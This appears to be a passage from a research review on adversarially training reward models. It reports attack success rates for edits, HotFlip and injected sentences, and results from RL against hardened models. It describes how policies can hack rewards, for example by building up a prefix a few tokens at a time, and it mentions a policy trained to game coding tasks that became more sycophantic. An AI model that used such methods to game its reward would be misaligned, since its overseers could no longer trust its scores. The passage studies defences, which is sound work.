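Tamber and colleagues don't need to find answers that fool the reward model first. During training, they make one change to a response $y$ to produce $\tilde y$, and add a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss if the change raises the score:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

This is a squared hinge penalty, and $w$ sets its strength. An edit that lowers the score isn't penalized, while one that raises it by two points is penalized four times as much as one that raises it by one. The usual loss doesn't change when a prefix adds the same bonus to both answers, because the bonus cancels, but the hinge penalty applies to the bonus itself.

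In principle, this penalty could protect against unsafe answers without safety labels. If an unsafe answer starts below the safe one and no prefix can raise its score, it will stay below. But the penalty covers only the kinds of edit used in training, and it can't correct an unsafe answer that already scores higher. It would also train the reward model against raising scores for useful additions, such as a missing warning.

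The researchers used this penalty with three kinds of change from their attacks: a rudimentary edit, a HotFlip token replacement and an injected unrelated sentence.

A fourth method, embedding perturbation, uses the ordinary loss instead of the hinge penalty. It adds a small random change to the vectors that represent the tokens, then takes one gradient step that increases the training loss, keeping the total change within a fixed radius. The reward model then trains on both the clean and the perturbed versions.

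Combined training applies the embedding perturbation and one randomly chosen change from the other three kinds to every response. The table shows attack success rates for 3-billion-parameter reward models, using the same search and success criteria as the original attacks. The last column again uses the easiest criterion, which counts any rise in the chosen answer's score as a success.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Words that fit the context | Unrelated sentence |
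|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| HotFlip, stronger penalty | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% | 1.04% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, ordinary | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |

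Combined training reduced the success of the first two attacks by about 30 points. It also cut the number of successes with unrelated sentences from about 470 in 20,000 trials to about six. The test sentences were new to the reward model but came from the same sources as the training sentences, and the researchers didn't search for the most effective one.

Tamber and colleagues trained a more robust model than the combined one by using HotFlip training with a penalty 32 times stronger than the standard one. This cut the success rate of rudimentary edits to 30.3% and of HotFlip to 42.0%. The model's average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks was 62.8%, half a point below the undefended model's. Developers may therefore be able to make reward models much more robust before accuracy suffers.

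The last row complicates the case for adversarial training. The Skywork model has the same base model as the others and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, had no adversarial training. Yet it resisted the edits about as well as the combined model, and attacks on it needed more steps on average. Better ordinary data may make scores less sensitive to edits, or it may widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers, so that closing it takes more edits. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. The researchers did not test whether combining Skywork's data with adversarial training would improve robustness further, because Skywork hasn't released the 26 million pairs.

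### Robustness to attacks left out of training

Combined training included three of the four attacks in the table and improved robustness least against the one it left out, replacement with words that fit the context. That attack's success rate barely changed, though the attack took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Some of its successes probably reflect real improvements to the answer, so the true failure rate is probably below 97%.

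Tamber and colleagues also measured whether stronger training on one kind of attack was associated with greater robustness to others. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means that robustness always rises with training strength. For reward models, training on rudimentary edits correlated at 0.86 with robustness to HotFlip and 0.67 with robustness to words that fit the context, but only 0.17 with robustness to injected sentences. Training on injected sentences carried over better to the three editing attacks, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.64.

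They conclude that defences against edits don't reliably protect against injection, or vice versa. The evidence is stronger for search models than for reward models. One search model trained against injection became slightly easier to fool with edits. Among reward models, the clearest example is embedding perturbation, which raised the success rate of injected sentences from 2.3% to about 4% at both its weakest and strongest settings.

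A longer search can also undo much of an apparent gain. In a test on a search model, training on rudimentary edits cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9% when the attacker could score about 8,000 texts. When the attacker could score 16 times as many, training cut the rate only from 99.7% to 78%. The researchers report no such comparison for a reward model, but the same problem is likely, because the training penalises one edit at a time while the attack makes hundreds. The squared penalty is also very small for small increases. An edit that adds 0.05 points receives 1/400 of the penalty for one that adds a full point, yet a hundred such edits could add five points. A policy that builds up a prefix a few tokens at a time could raise its reward in the same way.

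Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report better generalisation with a different design. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations, while a "hacker" policy searches for exploits. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. Exploits also generalised across domains, and a hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic. HARVE, which edits a reward model's final layer, also works on internal states, and Liu and colleagues found that it outperformed fine-tuning. Neither result implies protection against gibberish, because broad habits such as flattery may leave a common trace in those states that strings of odd tokens do not.

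### RL against the hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested whether a more robust reward model produces a better policy by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

With $\beta = 0.01$, the judge preferred the policy trained against the most strongly hardened reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary one in 42.5%. With $\beta = 0.02$, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The average advantages were 0.07 and 0.10 points, respectively, on a scale from −2 to 2, which are small but statistically significant. RL against the ordinary reward model improved on the original chatbot by 0.29 and 0.21 points.

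The ordinary run therefore hadn't collapsed. The experiment shows that hardening helps when reward hacking is mild, but it doesn't test the case where a policy finds a phrase that fools the reward model on most prompts. The runs also made only one pass through the prompts, so they don't show whether hardening delays a later decline, as it did in Adv-RM.

Policies trained against the hardened reward models also diverged less per token from the starting model, which Tamber and colleagues interpret as less reward hacking. The losses on ordinary held-out pairs support this interpretation. The most strongly hardened reward model had a slightly higher loss on those pairs than the undefended one (0.158 compared with 0.157), yet it produced a better policy. Its advantage must come from something those pairs don't measure, most likely robustness to unusual answers.

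### Outside attacks and unsafe answers

A limited search found no independent attack on any of these retrained reward models. Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM's reward models with Adv-RM, and Tamber and colleagues ran their own attacks on their models. Tamber and colleagues point out that neither the RRM nor the Adv-RM experiments tested the retrained models against standard attacks. They have released their models and code, and TOMPA needs only a reward model's scores, so other researchers could run TOMPA on those models.

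Almost all the safety results come from unaltered answers. RRM improved by 5.4 points on RewardBench's safety pairs, while Adv-RM's retraining left accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.1% compared with 85.4%. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 96.7%, compared with 93.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. These scores measure how well a reward model recognises ordinary harmful answers, but they don't test if added text could make it overrate them.

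Tamber and colleagues took their attack prompts from RewardBench 2, which includes safety questions, but they don't report results for those questions separately. They chose to define failure by rankings alone, which avoids having to decide what counts as harmful. They suggest next adding pairs of safe and unsafe answers, as earlier work on chatbots has done, and training a model so that edits can't make the unsafe answer more likely and the safe one less likely.

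A retraining experiment on a reward model would have to measure the score gap between safe and unsafe answers as well as the effect of the added text. Suppose retraining reduced the amount a prefix adds to an unsafe answer's score from 3 points to 1, but also reduced the gap from 4 points to 0.5. The weaker prefix would now push the unsafe answer above the safe one.
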